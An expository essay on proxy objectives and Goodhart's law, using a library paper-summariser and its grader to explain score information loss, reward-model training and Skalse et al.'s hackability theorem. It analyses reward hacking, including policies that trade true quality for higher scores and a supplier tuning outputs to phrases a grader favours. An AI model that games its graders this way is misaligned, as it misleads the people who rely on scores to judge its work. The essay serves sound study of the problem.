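# What a finite score cannot capture: evaluation functions, proxy objectives and Goodhart's law

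## What are evaluation functions, proxies and Goodhart's law?

An evaluation function is a rule that assigns a score to an output or a course of behaviour. Exam marks come from such rules, as do the pass or fail results of automatic software tests. In machine learning, developers often also use an evaluation function to train a system to produce whatever the function scores highly. The score holds much less information than the thing scored. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim at it. One explanation of the law starts from the information that a score loses. Every score loses some information about an output, but a score is dangerous to maximise only when the lost information bears on the output's value.

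### A summariser and its grader

Suppose a university library uses a language model to write one-page summaries of research papers, and a second program, the grader, gives each summary a mark from 1 to 10. Each summary is an output. The model's policy is its rule for choosing what to do in each situation, which here means what to write about each paper. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the policy usually assigns probabilities to many possible summaries of a paper. The grader is an evaluation function, which takes a paper and a summary and returns a mark.

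The library wants summaries that let researchers judge correctly whether to read a paper, and that do not mislead the many people who will never read it. A summary's true value is how well it meets that standard, whether or not anyone can measure it. A specialist could estimate it closely by spending an hour comparing the summary with the paper, but no library can pay for thousands of such comparisons. The library therefore uses the mark as a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the true value.

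The remainder is everything about a summary that its score does not determine. Much of it is harmless, such as the choice between "but" and "however". But suppose two summaries describe the same trial of 120 patients. One gives the number correctly, the other gives it as 12, and both score 8. Accuracy about the size of the trial is then an omitted quality, because it affects a summary's true value but not its score.

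The score error is the mark minus the true value, on a common scale, so it is positive when the mark is too high. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the true objective as $r^*(x,y)$ and the proxy as $\tilde r(x,y)$, where $x$ is the input (the paper) and $y$ the output (the summary). Their "proxy gap", $r^* - \tilde r$, is the score error with its sign reversed. They count a reward as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true objective's order of preference. A grader that marked every summary too high by the same amount would still preserve that order, despite making an error on every summary.

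Many graders are reward models, networks that developers train on human or AI judgements and then use as the target when they train another model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual procedure starts with people who read two summaries of the same paper and choose the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns those choices into scores. It sets the probability that a rater prefers summary $a$ to summary $b$ at

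$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

so that equal scores mean even odds and a wide gap means near-certainty. Developers adjust the network until its scores make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. They then train the policy $\pi_\theta$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r_\phi(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The left-hand term is the average score of the summaries the policy writes. The right-hand term measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, typically the same model before this training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement.

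Other graders use an AI judge instead of raters. Wang and colleagues point out that the policy is then trained towards a compression of another model's approximation of human values. Developers can also replace judgement with a program that checks the output. For example, a program might confirm that every number in a summary occurs somewhere in the paper. It would do this without error, but it would still pass a summary that attached the right number to the wrong drug.

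Optimisation pressure is how strongly outputs or policies are selected for a high score. In the simplest case, the model drafts several summaries of each paper and the library keeps the one with the highest score. The pressure is light with two drafts and heavy with ten thousand. In training, a longer run or a smaller $\beta$ usually adds pressure. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) includes pressure in its description of a system, so the same evaluator under a harder search is a different case. On that view, calling the library's grader adequate requires stating how hard the search against it will be. The paper also attributes the gap between score and quality to the proxy rather than to the optimiser's intentions. Picking the highest-scoring of ten thousand drafts, for example, involves no intention to cheat.

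### Measuring a system and shaping one

A library deciding whether to buy the summariser can run the finished model on 500 papers and average the grader's marks. The grader will overrate some summaries and underrate others. If these errors roughly cancel across the summaries this model writes, the average is a fair guide to their quality.

When a developer trains the model on the same grader, high-scoring summaries become more common, including those the grader overrates. The grader's errors at the top of the scale now matter most. The same grader can therefore be good enough to guide the purchase but fail as a training target.

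People start using a measure as a target without saying so. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a work sceptical of AI, lists three ways this happens to a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models: developers train on public data that include its items, report results selectively, or tune models to its raters' preferences. The score then correlates less with the underlying ability and "increasingly measures the optimization process itself". The work also argues that a fixed test cannot show how a system will perform when conditions change. This separate objection would apply even to a test that no developer had seen.

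Researchers have mostly studied benchmark scores and reward-model scores separately. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, treats both literatures as evidence about proxies under optimisation pressure, but it claims only that the problems are similar in structure, not that they have a single settled cause. This caution seems right, because scores can be inflated in different ways. One model may have memorised leaked test items, while another may have drifted into a style that its reward model overrates. Fresh test items would expose the memorisation but not necessarily the style.

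### From monetary policy to a general adage

Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the Bank asked him to find out whether the demand for money in Britain, meaning how much money people would hold, could be predicted from incomes and interest rates. The results, published in 1970, suggested a fairly stable relationship for both narrow money (M1) and a broader measure (£M3) that included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used this work as one argument for ending direct controls on bank credit, since a stable relationship meant that it could limit credit through interest rates alone.

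The new regime began in 1971. Over the next two years broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could account for, and the equation failed "within a couple of years of being estimated". Critics blamed lax monetary policy. Goodhart attributes much of the growth to the change of regime itself, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering higher interest. At one point some borrowers could arguably profit by redepositing the money they borrowed.

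The equation for M1, meanwhile, kept working. Equations of this kind performed poorly in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and the worst failure was almost always in the equation for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. That pattern is better evidence for the law than the breakdown of one British equation, but it is weaker than an experiment because central banks do not choose their indicators at random.

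Goodhart turned the observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia in 1975. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". (In his memoir's version, a government relies on the regularity and it collapses, without the "tend to".) Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart’s Law?* that the law concerns genuine relationships that depend heavily on the institutions in place when someone collected the data. The library's grader may likewise track quality very well among summaries written before anyone trained a model on its marks.

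The version that most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *‘Improving ratings’*, Strathern (1997) wrote of the audit of British universities, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She drew on *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, where Hoskin (1996) had written that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Her own example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes students less well the more everybody expects to get one. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* that the American psychologist Donald Campbell arguably came before them all. He warned that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it and distort whatever it monitors.

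Strathern's sentence applies far more widely than Goodhart's but is less exact. It does not specify how a measure fails or how much pressure makes it fail. It also leaves open whether the thing being measured gets better or worse. For example, a degree class can become useless for ranking students even while the students learn more than they used to.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant try to separate the different processes that people group under Goodhart's law. They define a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In their basic model, a "regulator" cares about a goal $G(s)$ over possible states $s$ but cannot act on it directly. The regulator therefore permits only states in which a metric $M(s)$ reaches a threshold $c$, and raising $c$ increases the optimisation pressure.

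In the regressional case, the metric $M$ is the goal $G$ plus random noise. States with a very high $M$ tend to have both a high $G$ and high noise, so their true worth falls short of their score. "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" holds that no inexact metric avoids this. The failure is mild in the paper's simple model, because the selected states are still better than average. For example, the top-marked summary out of a hundred drafts is probably good, but the grader probably overrated it.

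Extremal effects arise when selection reaches cases where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. The regulator may have fitted too simple a curve to ordinary cases, or the relationship itself may change past some point, as when the wind is stronger than a gauge was designed to measure and the readings come out too low. If longer summaries were better within the range of the grader's training data, heavy selection may produce summaries that are too long to use but still get higher marks.

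Causal effects arise when the regulator intervenes on the system as well as choosing among its states. The regulator may act on a cause that the metric and goal share, on a step between them, or on the metric itself, and the action can break the link that made the metric informative. This can happen even when the regulator understands the system. For example, a planner may understand wind speeds perfectly and still find that a field full of windmills has slowed the wind. In the summariser's case, careful readers of a paper tend to quote exact figures, so figures correlated with accuracy in the grader's training data. Instructing the model to include more figures raises its mark but doesn't make it read more carefully.

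Adversarial effects require a second party with its own goals. That party may act knowing what the regulator will later select for, or respond to an incentive the regulator has created. Manheim and Garrabrant call the second case a cobra effect. The name comes from a story, which they do not vouch for, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. If the library pays the summariser's supplier by the average mark, the supplier has reason to find out which stock phrases the grader favours and build them into the summariser.

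The mechanisms often occur together, and Goodhart's own case seems to involve two of them. The banks were pursuing their own profits, which looks adversarial, while the Bank of England had changed the system that generated the data, which looks causal. "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" acknowledges that its categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed.

### The claim in four premises

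The explanation that starts from lost information can be set out as four premises:

1. A finite score gives many different outputs the same mark.
2. Some of the outputs that it ties, or puts in the wrong order, differ in true value.
3. Optimisation selects among those outputs non-randomly.
4. True value suffers.

Wang and colleagues call a version of this the "Proxy Compression Hypothesis". In their model, the true objective depends on a rich set of features $z$, including truthfulness, tone and safety. The evaluator is $e(x,y) = C(z;x,y)$, where $C$ is a compression that gives many behaviours the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument might score the same. Training then pushes the policy towards outputs that score high but have little true value, because high scores take less effort to reach that way. They add that the policy and evaluator adapt to each other during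 training, which often stabilises the evaluator's blind spots instead of removing them. Although they call this a hypothesis, they also describe reward hacking, the pursuit of a proxy at the expense of the real objective, as the "inevitable consequence" of optimising under such compression.

An argument for inevitability needs all four premises, and each needs separate support. Counting can establish that many summaries share a mark, but showing that any two of them differ in worth requires knowing what the library's readers care about. Even where tied summaries do differ, a procedure that chose among them at random would favour neither accurate nor inaccurate ones, so the claim also needs evidence about how a given search behaves. It needs evidence of harm too, because training on the grader might improve the qualities that the mark reflects by more than it damages the ones it omits. The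 library would then have better summaries than before, though the marks would exaggerate the improvement.

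## How much of an output can a finite score record?

The first premise is that a finite score gives many different outputs the same mark. "Finite" can mean that an evaluation function has finitely many possible scores, reports fewer numbers than the output has qualities, checks finitely many cases, or uses a scoring rule of finite length. When outputs outnumber the possible scores, counting proves the premise. The other three limits force different outputs to share a score only under further conditions, and a rule of finite length can still give every output a different score.

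### Counting outputs and scores

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and picks each one from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of 50,000 allows 50,000 outputs of one token and 2.5 billion outputs of two. For an output of 1,000 tokens, about the length of a full page, the number is

$$50{,}000^{1000} \approx 2^{15{,}610}$$

because $\log_2 50{,}000$ is about 15.61. Written out, this number has 4,699 digits.

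Suppose the library's grader reports its score as a 16-bit number, which has at most $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ values. A level set is the set of all outputs that receive the same score. If the grader divided the possible summaries of a paper as evenly as possible, each level set would contain about $2^{15{,}594}$ of them. Any less even division would make at least one level set larger, so some level set is at least that big whatever rule the grader follows. If the score were instead a whole number from 1 to 10, the figure would rise to about $2^{15{,}606}$.

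By the pigeonhole principle, if there are more possible outputs than scores, at least two outputs must share a score. A 16-bit score has 65,536 possible values, which is enough to give every one-token answer from a 50,000-token vocabulary its own score, but not every two-token answer. The principle does not imply that every score is shared by many outputs. If a grader reserves a 10 for one particular summary and divides the other nine marks among the rest, a 10 identifies that summary completely.

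### Allowing for the predictability of text

Nearly all of those $2^{15{,}610}$ sequences are gibberish, so a fairer count allows for how predictable real text is. The usual measure is entropy, which Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) describes as the average number of binary digits needed per letter when the text is coded as efficiently as possible. An output with an entropy of $H$ bits is as uncertain as a choice among $2^H$ equally likely possibilities.

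Shannon estimated the entropy of English by asking people to guess the next character of a passage. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) gives his result as about 1 bit per character. The entropy would be 4.8 bits per character if all 26 letters and the space were equally likely. The lecture slides *Entropy of English* give a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits for his experiments. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports an average of 4.48 characters per token for summaries of narratives, so at 1 bit per character, 1,000 tokens of such text carry about 4,480 bits.

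Researchers can also use a language model as the guesser, since it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Zhong and colleagues ran Llama-3.3-70B over 925 stories from Reddit and found an average of 2.56 nats per token, which is about 3.69 bits, or 3,690 bits per 1,000 tokens. This is an upper bound on the entropy, because an imperfect model predicts text less well than the best possible one. Scheibner and colleagues found that the estimate for web text fell as the models received more context and had not levelled off at around 10,000 characters. They discuss an older conjecture that the entropy per character shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the length of the preceding text. If so, the total entropy of a text would still grow roughly as $\sqrt{N}$, and a long enough text would contain more information than any fixed-size score could record.

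Graders often mark text that a trained assistant wrote, which is more predictable than human fiction. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the "branching factor", the effective number of choices a model has at each token. In Llama models it averaged about 12 before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant and about 1.2 afterwards. On story writing, models from another project had a branching factor of about 2.17 after similar training. A branching factor of 1.2 gives about 263 bits per 1,000 tokens. This is probably an underestimate, since the experiments discarded the least likely tokens at each step before sampling.

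To find what a score leaves unrecorded, let $Y$ be the output and $S$ its score. Anyone who knows the output can work out the score, so the two together have the same entropy as the output alone. It follows that

$$H(Y \mid S) = H(Y) - H(S) \ge H(Y) - 16$$

where $H(Y \mid S)$ is the average uncertainty about the output that remains once someone knows its score. A 16-bit score removes 16 bits at most.

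| Basis for the estimate | Bits in 1,000 tokens | Bits left after a 16-bit score, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence from a vocabulary of 50,000 | 15,610 | 15,594 |
| English at 1 bit per character | 4,480 | 4,464 |
| Reddit fiction (Zhong and colleagues) | 3,690 | 3,674 |
| Assistant models writing stories (Yang and colleagues) | 1,118 | 1,102 |
| Llama assistant models, average (Yang and colleagues) | 263 | 247 |

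Even the last row leaves the equivalent of about $2 \times 10^{74}$ equally likely outputs for each score, but the margin is smaller for shorter outputs. At the same number of bits per token, a 60-token answer carries about 16 bits, so a score designed around one model's habits could in principle nearly identify that model's short answers.

The entropy figures describe what a model usually writes, but selecting the best of ten thousand drafts favours unusual outputs, and further training changes the model's probabilities. The number of outputs an optimiser might reach therefore lies between the low estimates and the full $2^{15{,}610}$.

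### Level sets as a partition

Every output receives exactly one score, so each output belongs to exactly one level set. The level sets therefore form a partition of the outputs. *Physical limits of inference* (2007) defines the partition that a function induces as the family of the function's inverse images. For a grader, the inverse image of the mark 8 is the set of all summaries that score 8.

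Suppose that a summary of a drug trial states three facts, namely the drug, the number of patients and the result, and that each may be right or wrong. This gives eight kinds of summary. A grader that counts correct facts sorts them into four level sets:

| Score | Kinds of summary in the level set |
|---|---|
| 0 | All three facts wrong |
| 1 | Only the drug right; only the number right; only the result right |
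| 2 | Only the drug wrong; only the number wrong; only the result wrong |
| 3 | All three facts right |

If the library accepts every summary that scores 2 or more, it merges these four groups into two. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) says that one partition "refines" another when each group in the first lies wholly inside a group in the second. The marks refine the library's decisions, so a summary's mark determines the decision, but not vice versa.

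An evaluator can partition outputs without giving them numbers. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) considers a critic that judges whether two outputs are the same or different. Its verdicts are consistent if every output matches itself, the order of the pair makes no difference, and whenever $a$ matches $b$ and $b$ matches $c$, $a$ also matches $c$. The paper proves that a critic meets these conditions exactly when its verdicts can be reproduced by giving each output a label and checking whether the labels match. A critic that overlooks small differences can fail the last condition. For example, it might match 120 patients with 125, and 125 with 130, but not 120 with 130. Checking whether numerical scores are equal cannot fail in this way, because two numbers that equal a third also equal each other.

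Mahran states the main consequence as a lemma about anything that an agent computes from what it perceives. Applied to a score, it says that for any calculation $h$,

$$S(y) = S(y') \;\Rightarrow\; h(S(y)) = h(S(y'))$$

A calculation that uses only the score must give the same result for any two outputs with the same score. The two summaries, one giving 120 patients and the other 12, both score 8, so they have the same rank, earn the supplier the same bonus and fall on the same side of any pass mark.

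The lemma covers only what someone computes from the score alone. Reinforcement learning also uses the output: it makes the summary the model wrote more or less likely, by an amount that depends on the score. Two summaries with equal scores therefore receive equal reward but change the model in different ways. The lemma shows that the score does not favor either summary, but it does not show that training treats them alike.

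### What later processing cannot restore

The data-processing inequality extends this result from exact ties to information in general. Processing a piece of data can preserve or reduce the information it contains about anything else, but cannot add to that information.

Take one known paper. Let $Q$ be some fact about its summary, such as whether the number of patients is right, and let $T$ be anything that the library computes from the mark. Then

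$$I(Q;T) \le I(Q;S) \le I(Q;Y)$$

where $I(Q;S)$, the mutual information, is the average number of bits by which knowing the score reduces uncertainty about $Q$. The mark contains no more information about the error than the summary does, and a statistic that the library computes from the mark contains no more than the mark.

*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) states the inequality for systems that score a candidate text against a reference text. Rewriting the candidate cannot increase the information it shares with the reference, provided the rewriter has no further access to the reference. That condition matters for the library too, because a grader that also reads the paper can detect that 12 should be 120, while the summary alone may give no sign of the error. The inequality for the library therefore compares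 what the summary and the mark reveal about $Q$ with the paper held fixed.

The inequality also covers graders that behave randomly. An AI judge may give the same summary a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next, so the summary no longer belongs to a single level set. A 16-bit score still carries at most 16 bits of information about the summary.

### Fewer numbers than qualities

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, describe the limit in terms of dimensions instead of possible values. They represent an output by $N$ qualities and assume that an evaluation reports only $K < N$ numbers. They claim that such an evaluation must lose information, and add that they "impose no restriction on the functional form" of the rule that turns qualities into scores.

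One real number of unlimited precision can store several others. If a summary scores 0.72 for accuracy and 0.58 for clarity, alternating their digits gives 0.7528, and reading every other digit recovers each score. The same method works for any number of qualities, and for infinitely long decimals once there is a rule for numbers with two decimal forms. A single number can also store a whole text. If each token in a vocabulary of 50,000 has a five-digit number, writing those numbers one after another behind a decimal point encodes a 1,000-token output in 5,000 digits.

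A score with finite precision cannot record the whole of an arbitrarily long text. A 16-bit score can identify only one token, however its designer encodes the text.

For qualities that vary continuously, it would also be enough for the score to be continuous, meaning that it changes only slightly when the qualities change slightly. The digit-alternating score is not continuous. With clarity at 0.0000, raising accuracy from 0.4999 to 0.5000 moves the score from about 0.409 to 0.500.

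A continuous score must produce ties. If accuracy and clarity are the two coordinates of a plane, the score has a highest and a lowest point on any circle in that plane, and two arcs connect them. The score takes every value in between along each arc, so some point on one arc has the same score as a point on the other. (If the highest and lowest scores are equal, every point on the circle ties.) For larger $K$, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem gives the same conclusion, because it shows that for any $K$ continuous functions on a sphere in $K+1$ dimensions, some two opposite points match on all $K$ functions. Both arguments assume that the qualities can vary independently enough to trace out the circle or sphere.

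The mistake has a limited effect on Wang and Huang's own model because, when they describe how a system responds to evaluation, they assume directly that the evaluation rewards $K$ of the qualities and ignores the others.

For text, tied scores come from finite precision. Continuity alone does not force ties, because texts are discrete, and a reward model that worked in exact arithmetic might give every summary a slightly different score. Noise has a similar effect in practice, since a difference in the third decimal place means little if two runs on the same summary differ by half a mark.

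Rounding a continuous quality loses an infinite amount of information. *Relative Information Loss* (2012) studies functions of this kind, which are constant over whole ranges of their input. The share of information they lose does not depend on the number of ranges, so a scale of 65,536 marks loses the same share as a scale of ten, even though it conveys far more about the quality.

### Finitely many tests and rules of finite length

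Sometimes an evaluator tests a program or policy on a limited number of cases. If the library tests its summariser on 500 papers, any two policies that write the same summaries for those papers receive the same result, whatever they do with other papers. Mahran's definition of a test reflects this by fixing a set of cases, and a pass on a restricted set certifies nothing about cases outside it. The library can draw conclusions about other papers only by assuming that they resemble the 500, for example because it chose the 500 at random.

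An evaluator with a limited number of checks may still be able to tell individual outputs apart. *Mathematics and Coding are Universal AI Benchmarks* (2025) proves that for any output there is a coding task whose checker accepts that output and rejects every other. It also shows that weighted sums of finitely many such checks can approximate any bounded scoring function, under a technical condition on the outputs being evaluated. There are only finitely many 1,000-token outputs, so finitely many checks could in principle reproduce any scoring of them, though the number required may be extremely large.

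A score also records less if the evaluator reports only a total instead of the result of each check. Separate answers to 15,610 suitably chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough to identify any 1,000-token output. The number of yeses alone could take only 15,611 values, fewer than a 16-bit number allows.

A finite scoring rule, unlike a finite score, need not discard any of an output. For example, the instruction "return the output unchanged" is very short, but it preserves every token. Limiting a rule's length does exclude most of the possible ways of assigning scores to outputs, because there are far more assignments than short descriptions. A grader with a short rule may therefore be unable to match a complicated standard of value.

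The same distinction explains why the counting argument still applies to a larger grader. Replacing a reward model of 7 billion parameters with one of 70 billion makes the scoring rule about ten times longer, and the new model may be much better at detecting that a summary has the wrong number of patients. But if it still outputs one 16-bit score, it has at most 65,536 level sets. It can change which summaries tie, but the largest level set still has at least $2^{15{,}594}$ members.

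To record more about each output, the grader has to produce more bits. Five separate 16-bit marks could carry up to 80 bits, and a written critique could carry thousands. But if the developer then trains on a single 16-bit mark computed from the critique, the training signal for each output is again limited to 16 bits. Grading a million summaries with one mark each could give the developer up to 16 million bits about how the grader behaves, but each mark would still carry at most 16 bits about its own summary.

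Counting shows how many outputs must share a score, but not which ones. In principle, a grader could give the same score only to summaries that are equally good. The score would then leave out more than 15,000 bits of information about a summary, but nothing that the library cared about.

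## Can a score discard information and still be safe to maximise?

True value itself discards nearly everything about an output, since someone who knows only how good a summary is cannot work out its wording or even its subject. A score that ranks outputs exactly as true value does can therefore lose thousands of bits about each output and still be a safe basis for choosing between them. The second premise, that some of the outputs a score ties or misorders differ in true value, depends on which differences the score loses, so it does not follow from counting.

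### Scores that keep the order

An output $y$ has a true value $V(y)$ and a score $S(y)$. The score keeps the order if $S(y) > S(y')$ exactly when $V(y) > V(y')$. The scores need not equal the true values. For example, the grader that marked every summary too high by the same amount still kept the order.

A weaker condition allows the score to tie outputs of different value but never to rank a worse output above a better one. Any change that raises such a score leaves true value the same or higher. A change that leaves the score unchanged may still lower true value, so someone choosing among tied outputs may pick a worse one.

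A one-bit score is sometimes enough to pick the best option. Suppose the model drafts ten summaries of a paper, and a specialist gives the best one a 1 and the others a 0. The library keeps the draft marked 1. It doesn't need to know how good that draft is or how the other nine compare, so the marks can leave that information out without affecting the choice.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, prove a similar result for systems that act over many steps and receive a score, called a reward, for each action. A deterministic policy always does the same thing in the same situation. For any such policy, if each action it would take gets a reward of 0 and every other action gets −1, the policy earns the highest possible total. Any other policy with the same total differs from it only in situations that the original policy never reaches.

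Both scores depended on someone already knowing the answer. The specialist had to read ten drafts, and the designer of the two-valued reward had to know which policy to aim for. A search using a one-bit score also has no guidance until it finds an output marked 1, because all other outputs score 0.

### When a policy chooses at random

Because a language model's policy is partly random, training raises its average score, and an average depends on the gaps between scores as well as on their order. Suppose that there are only three possible summaries of a paper:

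| Summary | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | 0 |
| Fair | 6 | 2 |
| Excellent | 10 | 10 |

The score ranks all three summaries correctly. A policy that always writes the fair summary gets a score of 2 and a true value of 6. A policy that writes the excellent summary 40% of the time and the bad one 60% of the time averages 4 on both measures. Switching from the first policy to the second doubles the average score and lowers the average true value by a third.

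A one-bit score has the same weakness. If only the excellent summary earns a 1, a policy that writes it 10% of the time and the bad summary otherwise has an average score of 0.1, while a policy that always writes the fair summary scores 0. The first policy scores higher, but its average true value is 1, compared with 6 for the second. Always writing the excellent summary is still best by both measures, so the one-bit score would be safe if training always reached its maximum, but training often stops short of it.

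### Hackability and the three rooms

Skalse and colleagues define the danger as a relation between two rewards, a set of policies and an environment. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

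A proxy and a true objective form a hackable pair if some switch of policy raises the expected proxy and lowers the expected true value. If no such switch exists, the pair is unhackable. The definition does not depend on how an optimiser moves between policies, so a pair can be hackable even if a particular optimiser would never make the switch.

This example, adapted from one in the paper, illustrates the definition. A robot cleans a house with three rooms, A, B and C. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy counts only room A.

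| Rooms cleaned | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| B only, or C only | 0 | 1 |
| B and C | 0 | 2 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| A and B, or A and C | 1 | 2 |
| All three | 1 | 3 |

Moving from "clean B and C" to "clean A" raises the proxy from 0 to 1 and lowers the true value from 2 to 1. The robot's eight policies form 28 pairs, and the proxy reverses the order of only this one, but that is enough to make it hackable.

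Now suppose that the robot's only policies are "nothing", "A" and "all three". The proxy values are 0, 1 and 1, and the true values are 0, 1 and 3. The same proxy is now unhackable, because no policy with a higher proxy value has a lower true value. The proxy still leaves out rooms B and C, but the robot can no longer give them up in exchange for A. The owner may still be disappointed, since the robot gets the same proxy value for cleaning only A as for cleaning all three rooms.

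With all eight policies available, some omissions are safe. Skalse and colleagues show that a proxy is unhackable if it rewards only two of three equally valuable rooms, or if it gives 1 for every room when the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the third room is worth 3, the proxy scores cleaning the first two rooms higher than cleaning the third alone, although the first two are worth less to the owner (2.5 against 3). Their rule of thumb is that a proxy can omit details if all of them together matter less than any one detail it includes. They found no simple exact rule, and suggest checking that the proxy never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order to their true values. A house with 20 rooms has about a million sets, which makes more than 500 billion pairs to check.

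These safe cases also depend on the robot never choosing at random. The three-policy example becomes hackable if the robot can toss a coin between "nothing" and "all three", which averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 in true value. Switching from the coin toss to "A" then raises the proxy to 1 but lowers true value to 1.

### Why an unhackable proxy must rank every policy correctly

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises the coin. It relies on a policy's visit counts, written $F^\pi(s,a)$. These are the expected number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$, with later visits counting for less. The expected total reward is

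$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a)$$

A policy's expected reward is linear in its visit counts, because it earns the same reward each time it takes a given action in a given situation. Two policies with the same visit counts therefore have the same expected reward under every reward function.

The theorem covers any set of policies that contains some policy and all sufficiently small variations of it (formally, any set that contains an open set). The set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, meets this condition. On such a set, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all the policies identically, which Skalse and colleagues call equivalent, or if one gives every policy the same expected total, which they call trivial.

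The argument is simplest if a policy may toss a weighted coin once, at the start, to decide which of two policies to follow throughout. If a non-trivial pair of rewards is unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Mixing these two policies can produce any level in between, and every other policy lies some fraction of the way from worst to best under each reward. In the summariser example, the policy that always writes the fair summary is 60% of the way up by true value but only 20% by score. Switching from it to a mixture between those fractions, such as 40%, raises the score and lowers the true value. Such a switch is impossible only if every policy lies at the same fraction under both rewards, which means that both rank all policies the same way.

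A policy that chooses afresh at every step cannot follow the result of one coin toss throughout, so the general proof uses the visit counts directly. It treats each policy's visit counts as the coordinates of a point, so policies that earn the same under one reward lie on a flat surface. If the surfaces for two rewards cross, there is a wedge between them where the proxy is higher and true value is lower. When every small variation of a policy is available, at least one falls inside the wedge.

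The paper's abstract overstates the result by saying that, over all stochastic policies, two rewards "can only be unhackable if one of them is constant". A non-constant reward and twice that reward are also unhackable. The body of the paper correctly counts equivalent rewards as unhackable, though it calls them relatively uninteresting, and proves that no other non-trivial unhackable pairs exist. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) interprets the result as requiring a proxy to match the true reward up to scaling, and argues that this is too restrictive for a useful definition of a reasonable proxy.

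Scaling correctly describes expected totals but not the rewards at each step. Suppose a designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to every situation $s$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward whenever the system moves from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the factor that discounts each later step. Over a whole run the additions cancel, except for a term that depends only on the starting situation, which no policy can influence. Two rewards can therefore differ at every step and still rank all policies the same way.

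Under the theorem, a score can therefore discard almost everything about a policy and still be safe to maximise, provided that it preserves the expected true value up to a change of scale. Keeping some differences in value while dropping others does not meet this condition, so a designer cannot make a proxy safe over all stochastic policies simply by coarsening the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues show that excluding bad policies does not help either, since the result holds for the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best and for the set of all nearly deterministic policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the theorem differently. If some small change of policy raises one expected total and lowers the other, the pair is hackable, and if no such change exists, the two must rank policies identically. The paper extends this to a system that has the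 right reward but plans with an inaccurate model of its environment. Except in trivial and equivalent cases, the inaccurate model reverses the order of some pair of policies.

A real language model does not strictly meet the theorem's condition. A 1,000-token output has far more possible beginnings than any network has parameters, so adjusting the parameters cannot produce every small variation of the model's policy. But the argument about small changes also applies to parameters. If the direction that most increases expected score differs from the direction that most increases expected true value at some parameter setting, some small adjustment raises the score and lowers the value. The two directions are likely to differ somewhere for nearly any imperfect reward model.

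Training may not make that adjustment. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, since a single reversal counts however little harm it does and however unlikely training is to encounter it. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would undervalue doing so. They describe hackability as "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also conclude that learned rewards "cannot be safely optimized", but their theorem proves only that a harmful switch exists, and a given search may not find it.

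### Choosing from a finite list

When the library chooses among ten finished drafts, only the order of their scores matters, so the grader that scored the bad, fair and excellent summaries 0, 2 and 10 would always lead it to the best draft. The same grader could mislead training, where the policy can mix summaries in any proportion and the gaps between scores can also matter.

Skalse and colleagues prove that on a finite set of policies, a true reward always has some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. They start from the true reward and change it gradually into its opposite. Each policy's expected total reward changes smoothly, so two policies must tie before their ranking can reverse. Stopping at the first tie gives a proxy that scores two policies equally where the true reward ranks one above the other, but doesn't reverse the ranking of any pair.

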